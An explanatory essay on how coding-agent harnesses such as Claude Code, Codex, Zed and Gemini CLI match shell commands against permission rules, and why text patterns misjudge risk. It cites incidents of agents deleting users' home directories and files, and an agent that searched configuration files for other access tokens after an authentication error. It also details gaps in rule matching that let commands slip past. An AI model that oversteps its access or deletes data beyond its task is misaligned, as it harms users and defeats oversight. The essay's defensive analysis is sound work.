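# Why command-pattern allowlists and denylists misjudge the risk of coding-agent actions

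## What permission rules are and what makes a command harmful

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files and run programs on a developer's computer. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the model chooses the steps. Widely used examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Cursor, and Google's Gemini CLI. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out each step the model proposes and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a session can run to hundreds of these rounds. The agent has the privileges of the user who started it for the whole session.

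Many of an agent's steps are shell commands. The shell is a text interface that people and programs use to start other programs, so one short line can do almost anything the machine is capable of. A harness can build checks into its own file-editing tool because it implements that tool, but it can't build them into the programs that the shell starts. Before a program runs, though, the harness has the command string, which is the text of the command as the agent proposes it. Most harnesses compare this text with a list of patterns.

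A permission rule pairs a pattern with a verdict, which applies to every command string that the pattern matches. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an allow rule lets the command run without the user's approval, an ask rule makes the harness stop and ask the user, and a deny rule prevents the command from running. Codex has the same three verdicts under the names allow, prompt and forbidden. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, these verdicts govern which commands may run outside the sandbox, an operating-system restriction on what a program can reach. The allow rules form the allowlist, and the deny rules form the denylist.

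The lists vary widely in size. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default rules in Claude Code, 122 in VS Code's Copilot, 120 in Codex, 75 in Gemini CLI and 10 in the open-source agent OpenCode. Cursor shipped none, and its users could add only allow patterns.

An approver is whatever decides whether a proposed command runs. It can be a permission rule, a person answering a prompt, or a second model that reviews the agent's actions. A text-based approver reads the command, and perhaps the conversation, but does not observe the command's effects.

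### Command filtering before coding agents

Pattern lists were in use before coding agents existed. Cloud providers have long required their administrators to reach production (the live systems and data that users depend on) through a gateway server, or bastion host. *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures* (Notaro, Haeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the gateway intercepts each command an administrator types, compares it with a set of rules, and either forwards it to the target machine or returns an error. Operators write the rules by hand, using their own expertise and records of past commands.

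Rules are simple, easy to configure, and explainable. Notaro and colleagues also list four limits. First, new combinations of programs and arguments appear that no rule covers. Second, shell syntax is hard to cover without a complicated pattern language. Third, every system needs a default for commands that match no rule. Blocking them can delay urgent repairs during an outage, while allowing them can let a dangerous command through. Fourth, the risk level that an operator assigns to a rule may differ from the true risk of the commands it matches.

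Their table of examples gives a low rating to deleting one dated log file with `rm` and a high one to `rm -rf /bin/*`, because `/bin` holds the system's basic programs. That difference is visible in the command text, so a well-written rule can catch it. But the table also gives a high rating to a command that deletes whatever files a list names, and to `kill -9 12345`, which forcibly stops the process with that number. The text of these commands doesn't show what the list contains or which process has that number at the time, and stopping a hung test program would do no harm.

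Notaro and colleagues then trained a language model to replace the rules. It found several risky commands that the rule system had missed because it generalizes better over text. But its only input is still the command string, so it gives two uses of the same string the same rating, as a rule would.

### Reversibility and blast radius

The harm a command does depends mainly on its reversibility and its blast radius. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the effects, and how much time, effort and money that would take. Blast radius is how many systems and people, and how much data, the command can affect.

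"Undo" needs a stricter meaning than it usually gets. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever acted already has the authority to write that state back, without needing anyone else to step in.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

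A published password fails the third condition no matter how good the backups are. When exact restoration is impossible, compensation may still be available, such as a refund for a mistaken payment, but someone has to accept the remaining difference. A command can also stop being reversible because of events after it runs, which nobody could learn from reading the command. In small tests on synthetic files, Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy after a second writer had edited the same file. This recovered the original contents but erased the second writer's work.

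Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, 207 of which described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the reports made recoverability clear, the damage was permanent in 40% of cases, took substantial effort to repair in 29% and was easy to fix in 31%. In 42% of cases, the harm reached outside the project the agent was working on. The reports show that ordinary users do suffer permanent losses, but these shares probably overstate how often an agent's mistake is permanent, because people are more likely to publicly report a lost drive than a file they quickly recovered. The shares also don't measure the rate of harm per command.

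A request doesn't always show its blast radius. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the severity of agents' tool calls in an office setting. Its scale determines the scope of an email from the recipient named in the call, but scoring a calendar cancellation requires looking up the event and checking who is invited. Cancelling a private reminder and cancelling a meeting with outside guests are the same kind of call, but they affect very different numbers of people.

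### Harm and authorization

An action can also be wrong because nobody permitted it. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, call an action over-privileged when it exercises more authority than the user granted. Their example is `delete_user(7731)`, which is routine if an administrator asked for that account to be removed, but not if the request was to demonstrate a feature. They conclude that an action's safety depends on how it relates to the authority granted, and that the action's text does not contain this relation.

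The conclusion seems right for a rule that reads only the command. It is weaker for an approver that also reads the conversation, because the user's request describes at least part of what the agent is authorized to do. That description can be incomplete. In an incident from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorized a cancellation, but perhaps of a different job, and the one the agent picked could have belonged to a colleague.

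Separating harm from excess authority helps in judging permission rules, although Li and Zhao come close to treating them as the same thing. A user can authorize a deletion that turns out to be harmful because it destroys the only copy of a dataset, when neither the user nor the agent knew that the backup had failed. An agent can also delete an empty folder that the task gave it no reason to touch, which is unauthorized but does no harm. Waghmare and Sufi make a similar distinction in their scheme, where assigning an action a reversibility class doesn't replace assessing its severity or checking its authorization.

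### What a command string leaves out

Context, in what follows, means whatever decides a command's effect or permissibility but is not in its text. The main items are these:

- The working directory. A relative path such as `data/` names a different folder depending on where the command runs. The directory can matter even for a command that only reads: Claude Code prompts when a command moves to another directory and then runs git there, because, as Anthropic explains, git can execute hook scripts that the new directory contains.
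- The host. A `docker` command acts on whichever Docker server the client is connected to, on the laptop or elsewhere. Claude Code prompts when a flag in the command selects a different server, but a saved setting can select one too, and then the text looks the same as ever.
- Variables. In `curl $URL` the shell fills in the address only when the command runs.
- Credentials. One login may permit a command to do very little and another may permit it to delete everything. Anthropic describes an agent that met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A later command using such a token could read exactly like one that used the developer's own.
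- Remote state. The effect of a command on a server depends on what the server holds at that moment, including work that other people have added since the agent last looked.
- The code that the command invokes. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever is in `setup.py`, and `cargo build` runs build scripts that come with the project's dependencies. Database queries have the same problem in a milder form. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a query beginning with `SELECT`, the keyword for reading data, may still change data through the functions it calls.
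- The user's request. The same deletion may be the whole point of one task and an intrusion in another.

Some of these gaps are harder to close than others. A harness can easily find the working directory, and often the value of a variable. It can also read the code that a command invokes, but this is slow. To check remote state, it has to query a system that may change before the command arrives. The user's intent may not be written down anywhere.

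### Errors, and the prompt as a third outcome

An approver makes a false negative when it allows a harmful or unauthorized action, and a false positive, or false block, when it blocks a harmless and authorized one. Anthropic defines the false-negative rate as a share of dangerous actions and the false-positive rate as a share of benign ones. Overall accuracy doesn't separate the two errors. About 80% of the administrators' commands that Notaro and colleagues studied were safe, so a filter that allowed everything would have been about 80% accurate without stopping any dangerous commands.

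A rule that reads only the text gives one verdict to every use of the same text. Suppose a project defines a script called `db:reset`, which erases and rebuilds whichever database the variable `DATABASE_URL` names:

```
DATABASE_URL names a test copy on the laptop:   npm run db:reset
DATABASE_URL names the production database:     npm run db:reset
```

An allow rule for this command wrongly permits the second line (a false negative), and a deny rule wrongly blocks the first (a false positive). Rewriting the pattern does not help because the string to match is the same in both lines. How often either rule errs depends on how often each situation comes up.

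An ask rule doesn't commit to either error, because it passes the decision to a person, who may well know which database is connected. But the prompt may show the same command whichever database it is, so the prompt's value depends on who reads it and how closely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in production tools display a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the reader the least information.

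*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked software practitioners who use agents how closely they read permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (the answers overlap). A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports and probably overstate how carefully people read. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only 3 of 16 people read prompts carefully, while 13 used the "Always Allow" button simply to make prompts go away.

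Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of inattention, because most proposed commands are presumably harmless and an attentive reader would accept most of them too. People's own accounts of their habits are better evidence.

When practitioners do think a request over, they rely heavily on context. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 67.3% were less willing when the request did not fit the task. A one-line prompt doesn't tell them whether the environment is isolated or whether the request fits the task, so they have to work out both themselves.

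Users also create rules when they answer permission prompts. Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` includes an option to stop asking about commands of that form, which saves a rule for future sessions anywhere in the same repository. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenCode creates a pattern such as `git commit *` when a user chooses "always allow" for one commit. The user has reviewed one command in one situation, but the saved rule also approves matching text in situations the user has not seen. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may reflect only fatigue.

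## How Claude Code matches a command against its rules

A saved rule such as `git commit *` can cover more or fewer commands depending on how the harness compares it with them. Claude Code's matcher splits each command into parts, removes some words before looking for a match, and in a few cases checks which directory the agent is in.

### Precedence and wildcards

A full shell rule looks like `Bash(git log *)`. `Bash` is the tool Claude Code uses to run shell commands, and the pattern in parentheses matches any command string that starts with `git log`.

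Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `aws *` covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, so an allow rule for `aws s3 ls`, a command that only lists stored files, has no effect. An ask rule overrides a narrower allow rule in the same way.

The order also holds across settings files. Claude Code blocks a command if either the user's own settings or the project's shared settings deny it, even if the other file allows it. This makes deny rules dependable, but a deny rule that is too broad is awkward to fix. Adding an allow rule won't exempt a harmless command, so someone has to rewrite the deny rule.

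The wildcard `*` matches any text, including spaces, so one wildcard can span several arguments. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* notes that `git * main` matches both `git merge main` and `git push origin main`. A pattern with no wildcard matches one exact command. The space in `ls *` makes it match `ls -la` but not `lsof`, a different program, while `ls*` matches both.

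The position of the wildcard greatly affects which commands a rule covers. The rule `git log *` fixes the subcommand, which determines what git does. In `git * main`, the wildcard replaces the subcommand, so the rule covers both commands that read history and commands that rewrite it. Claude Code now warns at startup when it finds an allow rule of this form.

### What the matcher does before it compares

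Developers often chain commands on one line, as in `git status && npm test`, which runs the tests only if `git status` succeeds. Claude Code splits the line at `&&`, `||`, `;`, pipes, a single `&` and line breaks, and checks each part separately. The line runs without a prompt only if every part has permission. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches it, even a part inside a loop. For example, `cd /tmp && git clean -f` produces a prompt if there is an ask rule for `git clean *`, which deletes files that git isn't tracking.

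Splitting a compound command keeps an unreviewed command from running just because it is joined to a permitted one, but it also ignores how one part affects another. In `cd apps/shop && npm run deploy`, the `cd` determines which project's deployment script runs. Claude Code treats a `cd` into a folder inside the working directory as read-only, so with an allow rule for `npm run *` both parts pass. `cd apps/docs && npm run deploy` passes for the same reasons, although it deploys a different project.

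Claude Code also strips certain wrappers, which are programs that run another command in a modified way. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` stops the tests after 30 seconds, and a rule for `npm test *` matches it because Claude Code removes `timeout 30` before comparing. It also strips `time`, `nice`, `nohup`, `stdbuf` and a few shell keywords, and users can't change the list.

A command may begin by setting a variable. Claude Code ignores any such assignment when it checks deny and ask rules, but when it checks allow rules, it ignores only assignments to variables that Anthropic has classed as safe. In the earlier `db:reset` example, if the agent sets `DATABASE_URL` in the command itself, an allow rule for `npm run *` presumably doesn't match, and the user gets a prompt that shows the database's address. If the address is in a configuration file, the rule matches and the reset runs without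 a prompt.

A variable that Claude Code treats as "safe" is not necessarily harmless. Anthropic's example is `NODE_ENV`, which many JavaScript programs read to check whether they are running in test or production. The documentation suggests that Claude Code looks only at the variable's name and removes the whole assignment, including the value, before comparing the command with its rules. If so, an allow rule for `npm run *` matches `NODE_ENV=production npm run migrate` just as it matches the same command with `NODE_ENV=test`.

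Some commands need no allow rule. Claude Code has a built-in set that it regards as read-only, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `diff` and the forms of git that only read. These run without a permission prompt in every mode, apart from an optional restriction on paths outside the working directories, and users can add ask or deny rules for them. Several exceptions show Anthropic looking past the program's name:

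- `find` loses its read-only status when an option makes it delete files, write files or run other commands. An allow rule for `find *` doesn't cover those forms either.
- `find`, `sort`, `sed` and `git` prompt when the command contains an unquoted wildcard, because the shell replaces the wildcard with file names from the directory and those names become part of the command.
- When a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against its rules for editing. Permission for `git commit *` doesn't extend to the file.
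- A command that Claude Code can't fully parse prompts, as does any command longer than 10,000 characters.

In doubtful cases, Claude Code prompts the user. This avoids false negatives but adds prompts, which is a real drawback because many people skim them. Some of the extra prompts are hard to get rid of. A user can permanently approve `find build -type f -delete` by writing a rule for that exact text. But `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete` contains a `*`, which Claude Code treats as a wildcard, so it prompts every time unless the user writes a separate script to approve the command.

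In May, Claude Code prompted on any line that combined `cd` with `git`, whatever directory it named. It now works out where the `cd` leads and skips the prompt if the agent is already there. The old check produced false alarms for every agent that habitually began its commands by moving to the directory it was already in. No rewording of a pattern would have fixed that, because whether the prompt is needed depends on where the agent is.

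### Five commands and one settings file

Anthropic's May 2026 documentation includes a sample settings file, which it describes as allowing npm and git commit commands while blocking git push. npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript, and `npm run` starts a script that the project has defined. The file contains these patterns:

```
allow:   npm run *
         git commit *
         git * main
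         * --version
         * --help *
deny:    git push *
```

Anthropic says the current sample covers only npm scripts, git commits and a ban on pushes. The older file is still useful because people write patterns like `git * main` and two of the file's rules overlap. The table traces five ordinary commands through the older file, assuming Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks the user about any command that no rule settles.

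| Command | Matching rule | Verdict | In one setting | In another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git push origin feature/login` | deny `git push *` | Blocked | Backs up the developer's own unfinished branch | Adds unreviewed commits to a branch that a colleague is using |
| `git push origin main` | deny `git push *` and allow `git * main` | Blocked | Saves finished work in a personal project | Releases code to customers, because the company deploys from `main` |
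| `npm run deploy` | allow `npm run *` | Runs | Uploads a preview to a test site | Replaces the live site |
| `git reset --hard main` | allow `git * main` | Runs | Brings an empty branch up to date | Erases a day of uncommitted edits |
| `terraform apply` | none | Prompts | Creates a server in a test account | Replaces a production database |

The push to `feature/login` is the clearest false positive. If the user asked the agent to back up the branch, the push is harmless and authorized, but Claude Code still blocks it. An allow rule for feature branches would not help, because Claude Code checks deny rules first.

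The user could narrow the deny rule to `git push origin main`. That rule would let the backup through, perhaps after a prompt, but it would miss plain `git push`, which with git's usual settings pushes the current branch, even if that branch is `main`. The original rule, `git push *`, catches the plain form because a final wildcard after a space also matches the command with nothing after it.

Whoever wrote the rule `git * main` probably meant to allow switching to `main` or merging from it. The rule also permits `git reset --hard main`, which moves the current branch to the latest commit on `main` and makes the tracked files match it. Whether the reset loses anything depends on whether the directory holds uncommitted edits.

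The allow rule permits the deployment because it covers every npm script. A user who adds `npm run *` to avoid prompts for tests and builds also approves `npm run deploy` if the project defines a script with that name.

`terraform apply` changes cloud infrastructure to match a description in files. Neither its name nor its arguments appear in the sample, so the result depends on the permission mode. Manual mode prompts the user, `dontAsk` blocks the command, auto mode passes it to a model for review, and `bypassPermissions` runs it. The same command in the same project can therefore have any of these outcomes, depending on a setting unrelated to the infrastructure it affects.

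### Rules that name a runner

`npm run` looks up a script by name in the project's `package.json` file and runs the command it finds there. An allow rule for `npm run *` covers every script in that file, including any added later. A rule for only `npm run build` is much narrower, but it still allows whatever command `build` runs at the time, even if a developer has since added an upload step.

Other runners accept a whole command as their argument. Devbox, for example, sets up a project's development environment and runs commands inside it. Anthropic warns that a rule for `devbox run *` matches whatever comes after `run`, including a command that deletes the current directory and its contents. `npx`, `mise exec` and `docker exec` behave similarly. Claude Code does not strip these runners as it strips `timeout`, so it never compares the inner command by itself with the allow rules. Anthropic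 recommends one rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`.

That advice covers how broad the rule is, but not where the inner command takes effect. `docker exec` runs a command inside a named container, an isolated environment with its own files, so the same cleanup command might empty a disposable container or one that holds live data.

Even a rule like `git commit *` can let other code run, because a commit can trigger the project's hook scripts. These scripts usually check formatting, but they can run anything.

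### Why patterns on arguments are fragile

A user might try to close these gaps by putting the target into the pattern. Anthropic calls patterns that constrain arguments "fragile" and gives the example of `curl http://github.com/ *`, a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub. The rule fails to match if the agent puts an option before the address, uses `https` instead of `http`, follows a shortened link to GitHub, or stores the address in a variable.

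The example is even weaker than Anthropic's list suggests. According to the documentation, a space before a final wildcard is part of the rule, so the pattern requires a space directly after `github.com/`. An ordinary address such as `http://github.com/anthropics/claude-code` has no space there. If the matcher works as Anthropic describes, the rule covers little more than GitHub's front page.

A missed match in an allow rule causes an unnecessary prompt, but a missed match in a deny rule lets through a command the user meant to stop, unless another rule or the permission mode catches it. Arguments are therefore an especially poor basis for deny rules.

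WebFetch, Claude Code's tool for retrieving web pages, offers a more reliable way to restrict addresses. It takes the address as a separate input, so a rule can check the host name directly instead of searching for it among a command's options. Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and similar programs and allowing WebFetch for chosen domains, with a sandbox as a backup. A similar tool for databases could take the host as a separate input and check it against a list of test servers, but few of the programs that an agent runs through the shell have such a tool.

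### How other products do it

Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes a similar system in Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent. Its patterns are regular expressions, which are more exact than wildcards, and its order of precedence is also deny, ask, allow. OpenAI's Codex also applies the most restrictive matching rule, but it compares lists of arguments instead of raw text. A pattern of `gh`, `pr`, `view` matches commands that begin with those three words in that order. Extra spaces between the words make no difference, but an option placed between them prevents a match.

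According to Google's *Policy engine*, Gemini CLI instead gives each rule a priority number, and the matching rule with the highest number applies. A user can deny `git push` and then exempt pushes to feature branches with a higher-priority allow rule, which Claude Code's rule order doesn't allow. But a wrong priority number can cancel a prohibition. Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* adds that Gemini CLI splits chained commands and blocks the whole chain if any part is disallowed.

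Gemini CLI stopped serving free and personal subscription accounts on June 18, 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, so it now has fewer users to protect. Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) says that users with paid API keys still have access.

Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* covers Visual Studio Code, where each rule is set to true or false. A rule set to false makes the editor prompt the user for approval but doesn't block the command. In sessions that use the Copilot harness, the prompt may not appear, because the harness can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the rules.

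| Product | What it parses | What it restricts by default | When no rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zed | The command string, with chained commands split | Refuses recursive deletion of the root, home, current and parent directories | Asks |
| Codex | A list of arguments; splits only simple chains | The sandbox blocks network access and writing outside the workspace | Runs inside the sandbox; asks before going beyond it |
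| Gemini CLI | The start of the command, or a regular expression; chained commands split | Asks before shell commands, and before redirection even if a rule allows the command | Asks; refuses if no user is present |
| VS Code | Each subcommand, or the full line if the user chooses | Asks before risky commands such as `rm` and `del` | Asks, unless the harness has already approved the command |

Codex differs most from the others because its default does not depend on recognizing the command. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the operating system enforces the sandbox, which also covers any programs the command starts. `npm run deploy` would normally fail there whatever the script contains, because a deployment needs network access, which the sandbox blocks by default. Codex would then have to ask for approval to run it outside the sandbox.

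The sandbox also misjudges some commands. It makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, so an ordinary `git commit`, which has to write to that folder, would need approval too. It blocks a deployment to a test site just as it blocks one to production. The sandbox detects what a command tries to reach, which is a better guide than the command's name, but detecting that a program is trying to use the network doesn't show whose server it is trying to contact.

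An allow rule also has a greater effect in Codex than in a product with no sandbox, because it lets the command run outside the sandbox. Codex may suggest such a rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggested prefix carefully before accepting it.

### What rules do well

Despite the errors described above, text rules have the advantage of speed. Comparing a command with a few hundred patterns requires no model call, whereas Codex's optional automatic reviewer makes extra model calls that count toward the user's usage.

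Rules are also predictable: with the same settings, the same command always gets the same verdict, so a team can test its rules before relying on them. In Codex, a rule can include examples of commands it should and should not match, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the file. Zed has a built-in rule checker.

Zed's own documentation shows why such tests are worth running. Its quick-start example includes a pattern, `sudo\s+/`, that is supposed to require confirmation for `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator privileges. But the pattern matches only when a slash follows `sudo`, as in `sudo /usr/bin/apt`, so it misses the usual `sudo apt install`. The mistake is harmless in that example because the terminal asks for confirmation by default. If the default were to allow commands, most `sudo` commands would run without confirmation. The mistake is much easier to find and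 permanently correct than a lapse in a model's judgment.

An administrator can also audit rules. Teams can keep them in version control, where colleagues can review each change, and Claude Code lists every active rule with its source file. Codex can log each approval decision and whether it came from the configuration or the user, although this logging is off by default. After an incident, an investigator can identify the line that let a command through.

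The harness enforces the rules, so neither a persuasive argument from the model nor a misleading instruction in a file can change whether a command is allowed. Anthropic says the same of the user's own instructions, which shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. The one exception is that an add-on the user installs can approve a command that a deny rule refuses, unless the organization manages the settings or the user is logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan.

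Pattern lists are also incomplete against deliberate evasion, and both Anthropic and Microsoft caution that matching command text is not a security boundary.

These strengths matter most when the right decision depends little on context. Few developers ever want an agent to delete their whole home directory, so Zed's fixed refusal almost never gets in their way. A company whose agents should never change infrastructure can deny `terraform apply` everywhere and accept that this will occasionally block a harmless test. `git status` is safe nearly everywhere, so asking for approval would only tire the user. Commands such as `npm run deploy` and `git push` are harder for rules to handle because developers need them every day and their consequences depend on the project, the branch and the server.

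## Deleting files: the same rm -rf on scratch folders and on live data

`rm` is the shell's command for deleting files, and it doesn't move them to a trash folder. The option `-r` makes it delete a folder and everything inside, and `-f` stops it from prompting for confirmation or showing errors for files that don't exist. Developers need `rm -rf` as routinely as `git push`, and the damage it can do depends on what the folder holds and whether another copy exists.

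Most folders that developers delete with `rm -rf` contain files that a program can regenerate. `rm -rf dist && npm run build` removes the old build so that no stale files end up in the new one. `rm -rf node_modules && npm install` deletes a project's downloaded packages and fetches them again, a standard fix for a broken installation. An agent that has been testing a program may finish with `rm -rf /tmp/test-run`. In Claude Code, a deny rule for `rm -rf *` blocks all three lines, including the build and the installation that follow the deletions in the first two.

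Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates the severity of actions from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0, while deleting rows from a production database scores 7. On that scale, `rm -rf dist` would usually score close to 0, but it would score higher if `dist` held the only surviving build of an old release.

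### False positives on scratch files

In *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit*, a thread on Cursor's forum about a deleted workspace, a support reply recommends adding `Shell(rm)` to the deny list of Cursor's command-line version so that destructive removals always prompt. This rule matches only the program name, so it treats an empty temporary folder the same as a folder of original work. Someone who has just lost a workspace may still find the extra prompts worthwhile.

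Users seem to report blocked cleanups much less often than lost files, presumably because a blocked cleanup delays them by only a minute. One documented blocked cleanup involves CC Safety Net, a Claude Code add-on that checks commands before they run. According to NewReleases' *kenryu42/claude-code-safety-net v0.8.2*, the add-on had been blocking `rm -rf` on paths such as `/tmp/...`, `/var/tmp/...` and `$TMPDIR/...` when the agent's working directory was the user's home directory. Version 0.8.2 allows these deletions.

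Unlike most patterns, the add-on took context into account, but it used the working directory, which has no effect on an absolute path such as `/tmp/test-run`. The title of the related bug report also mentions false positives on "string literals in gh commands". `gh` is GitHub's command-line program, so the add-on had probably matched quoted text that the shell would never have run, such as a comment that mentions a deletion.

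A sample rule in Zed's documentation has a similar flaw. Its pattern, `rm\s+-rf\s+(/|~)`, blocks any `rm -rf` followed by a slash or a tilde. The rule is presumably meant to protect the root of the file system (`/`) and the home directory (`~`), but every absolute path starts with a slash, so it also blocks `rm -rf /tmp/test-run`.

The rule can produce different results for the same folder, depending on how the command writes the path. For a project in `/home/ana/shop`, the rule blocks `rm -rf /home/ana/shop/dist`. It doesn't match `rm -rf dist` run from the project directory, so Zed follows the sample's other settings and asks the user.

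Another Zed sample stops the editor's own deletion tool from removing system folders, the project's `.git` folder, and any folder named `node_modules`. The `.git` folder may hold the only copy of the project's history, while `npm install` can usually rebuild `node_modules`.

This table compares a blanket deny rule with Zed's sample pattern and the built-in rules that Zed applies to every user:

| Command | What it usually deletes | Deny `rm -rf *` | Zed's sample pattern | Zed's built-in rules |
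|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf dist` | Build output | Blocks | No match | No match |
| `rm -rf /tmp/test-run` | Temporary test files | Blocks | Blocks | No match |
| `rm -rf data` | Anything from test data to original research | Blocks | No match | No match |
| `rm -rf ~/Documents` | Personal files | Blocks | Blocks | No match |
| `rm -rf ~` | The whole home directory | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

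Rules based on location also produce false positives. Zhong and colleagues gave several agents 112 small file tasks, such as reading, copying or deleting one file. Gemini CLI completed 92% of the tasks inside the project folder but only 55% of those using an ordinary path outside it, and most of its failures came from a built-in policy that blocks outside paths. Claude Code completed 97% of the outside tasks. The test program approved every prompt, so Claude Code's result shows that asking interferes less with harmless work than refusing does, but not that asking is safer.

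### Built-in rules for the root and home directories

Zed always refuses to run an `rm` command that would delete the root, home, current or parent directory, regardless of the order of the options and even if the home directory is written as `$HOME`. No setting turns this off. Claude Code asks for confirmation instead of refusing when a command would remove the root or home directory, even in `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips other permission prompts. Anthropic calls this "a circuit breaker against model error".

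Agents have deleted live data by mistake. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, fegome90-cmd reports losing personal documents and configuration files on August 13, 2025, while troubleshooting with Cursor. Zhong and colleagues collected a case in which an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but didn't escape the character, so the command deleted the user's home directory instead.

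Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* retells a Reddit user's account from December 2025. Docker has an interest in such stories because it makes software for isolating programs. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three targets look like an ordinary cleanup, but the fourth is the home directory. A check that looks only at the first target would miss it.

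Rules against deleting the root or home directory are right nearly every time because the command itself contains most of the information needed to judge the risk. Unlike `data`, the paths `/` and `~` don't depend on the working directory. Deleting either one can destroy years of unrelated work, and hardly anyone wants an agent to do it.

AkitaOnRails' *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026) describes a sandbox where even `rm -rf ~` deletes only a temporary file system, because the real home directory isn't mounted there. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines. Users who follow that advice will mostly see the prompt about deleting the home directory in places where deletion does little harm. The prompt is still worth keeping, because it protects users who ignore the advice and one unnecessary prompt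 is only a minor inconvenience.

Blocking deletion of the current directory is harder to justify. Zed refuses `cd dist && rm -rf ./*`, which is a reasonable way to empty a build folder. The rule is most useful when an agent has lost track of which directory it is in.

A refusal also protects users who approve a command by mistake. In *System security failure*, another Cursor forum thread, a user asked an agent to check which files in a repository were still in use. The agent proposed deleting the home directory, and the user, who had backups, admits carelessly clicking to accept. Claude Code's prompt would give such a user another chance to notice the mistake, but Zed's refusal would stop the command.

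### What the narrow rules miss

A rule for the home directory itself doesn't cover the folders inside it. *Critical incident*, also on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that left its repository and deleted the user's Documents folder. According to the reply, Cursor's protection for files outside the project applies to its editing tools but not to terminal commands such as `rm`.

Variables can also change what a command deletes. `rm -rf $OUT/*` normally empties the folder that `OUT` names, but if `OUT` has no value, the shell expands the same string to `rm -rf /*`, which targets everything in the root directory.

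Often the command string contains no deletion command. In *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, a Cursor user asked an agent to rename two repositories and create a release archive. The agent wrote a JavaScript packaging script and ran it with `node`. The command included a source folder and a version number but no output folder.

The script emptied its output folder before copying files into it. The default output folder was the one where the user kept daily notes and projects, and the script deleted everything there, including the `.git` folder with its history. Clearing the output folder first is normal practice, as in `rm -rf dist && npm run build`. An approver could have spotted the danger only by reading the script and knowing what the output folder contained.

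Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents notice such deletions. They built 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a code checker or a cleanup script, also deleted or overwrote files it should have left alone. Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, failed to prevent the damage in 10 of them. Codex asked the user every time, but its prompts showed the command but not the files it would delete. The researchers planted the damage, so the test doesn't show how often real projects contain such scripts. Newer models may also inspect them more carefully.

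### GitLab's deleted database, January 2017

People made the same kind of mistake before coding agents existed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a deletion that was correct on one server and disastrous on another. GitLab.com, which hosts software projects, ran a primary database server, `db1`, which handled all its traffic, and a secondary, `db2`, which kept a copy in case `db1` failed.

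On the evening of January 31, a surge in load broke the copying process, so the engineers had to rebuild the secondary. This requires an empty data directory, so an engineer wiped the one on `db2` and started the program that copies the database across, but the program hung with no output showing why.

At about 23:30 UTC, an engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left files behind and decided to wipe the directory again. This time the deletion ran on `db1`. The engineer noticed and stopped it after a second or two, but according to GitLab's first report, only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained.

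The postmortem doesn't quote the command, but both deletions targeted the database's data directory. The important difference was which server each ran on. A rule against such deletions would have prevented the disaster but also blocked a necessary step in the repair.

The correct deletion also made the mistaken one harder to undo. GitLab would normally have switched to the secondary database, but the engineers had just wiped it. The daily backups had been failing because the backup program was the wrong version, and a mail server had rejected the emails warning staff of the failures. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers.

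The engineers recovered most of the data from a copy that one of them had made about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of data instead of about six. Moving the data back took around 18 hours, and GitLab estimates that it lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Even an approver who knew which server the command would run on could have underestimated the harm, because the staff believed they had working backups.

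GitLab chose not to restrict what its engineers could run. It planned to make the command line show more clearly which server an engineer was using, to take hourly snapshots, and to test its backups automatically. It argued that a safer version of `rm` would guard against one kind of accident but not against disk corruption or the many other causes of data loss. That is a good argument for investing in recovery, though a company can also restrict commands. A coding harness could similarly show the server's name in its approval prompts.

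### What a sandbox protects

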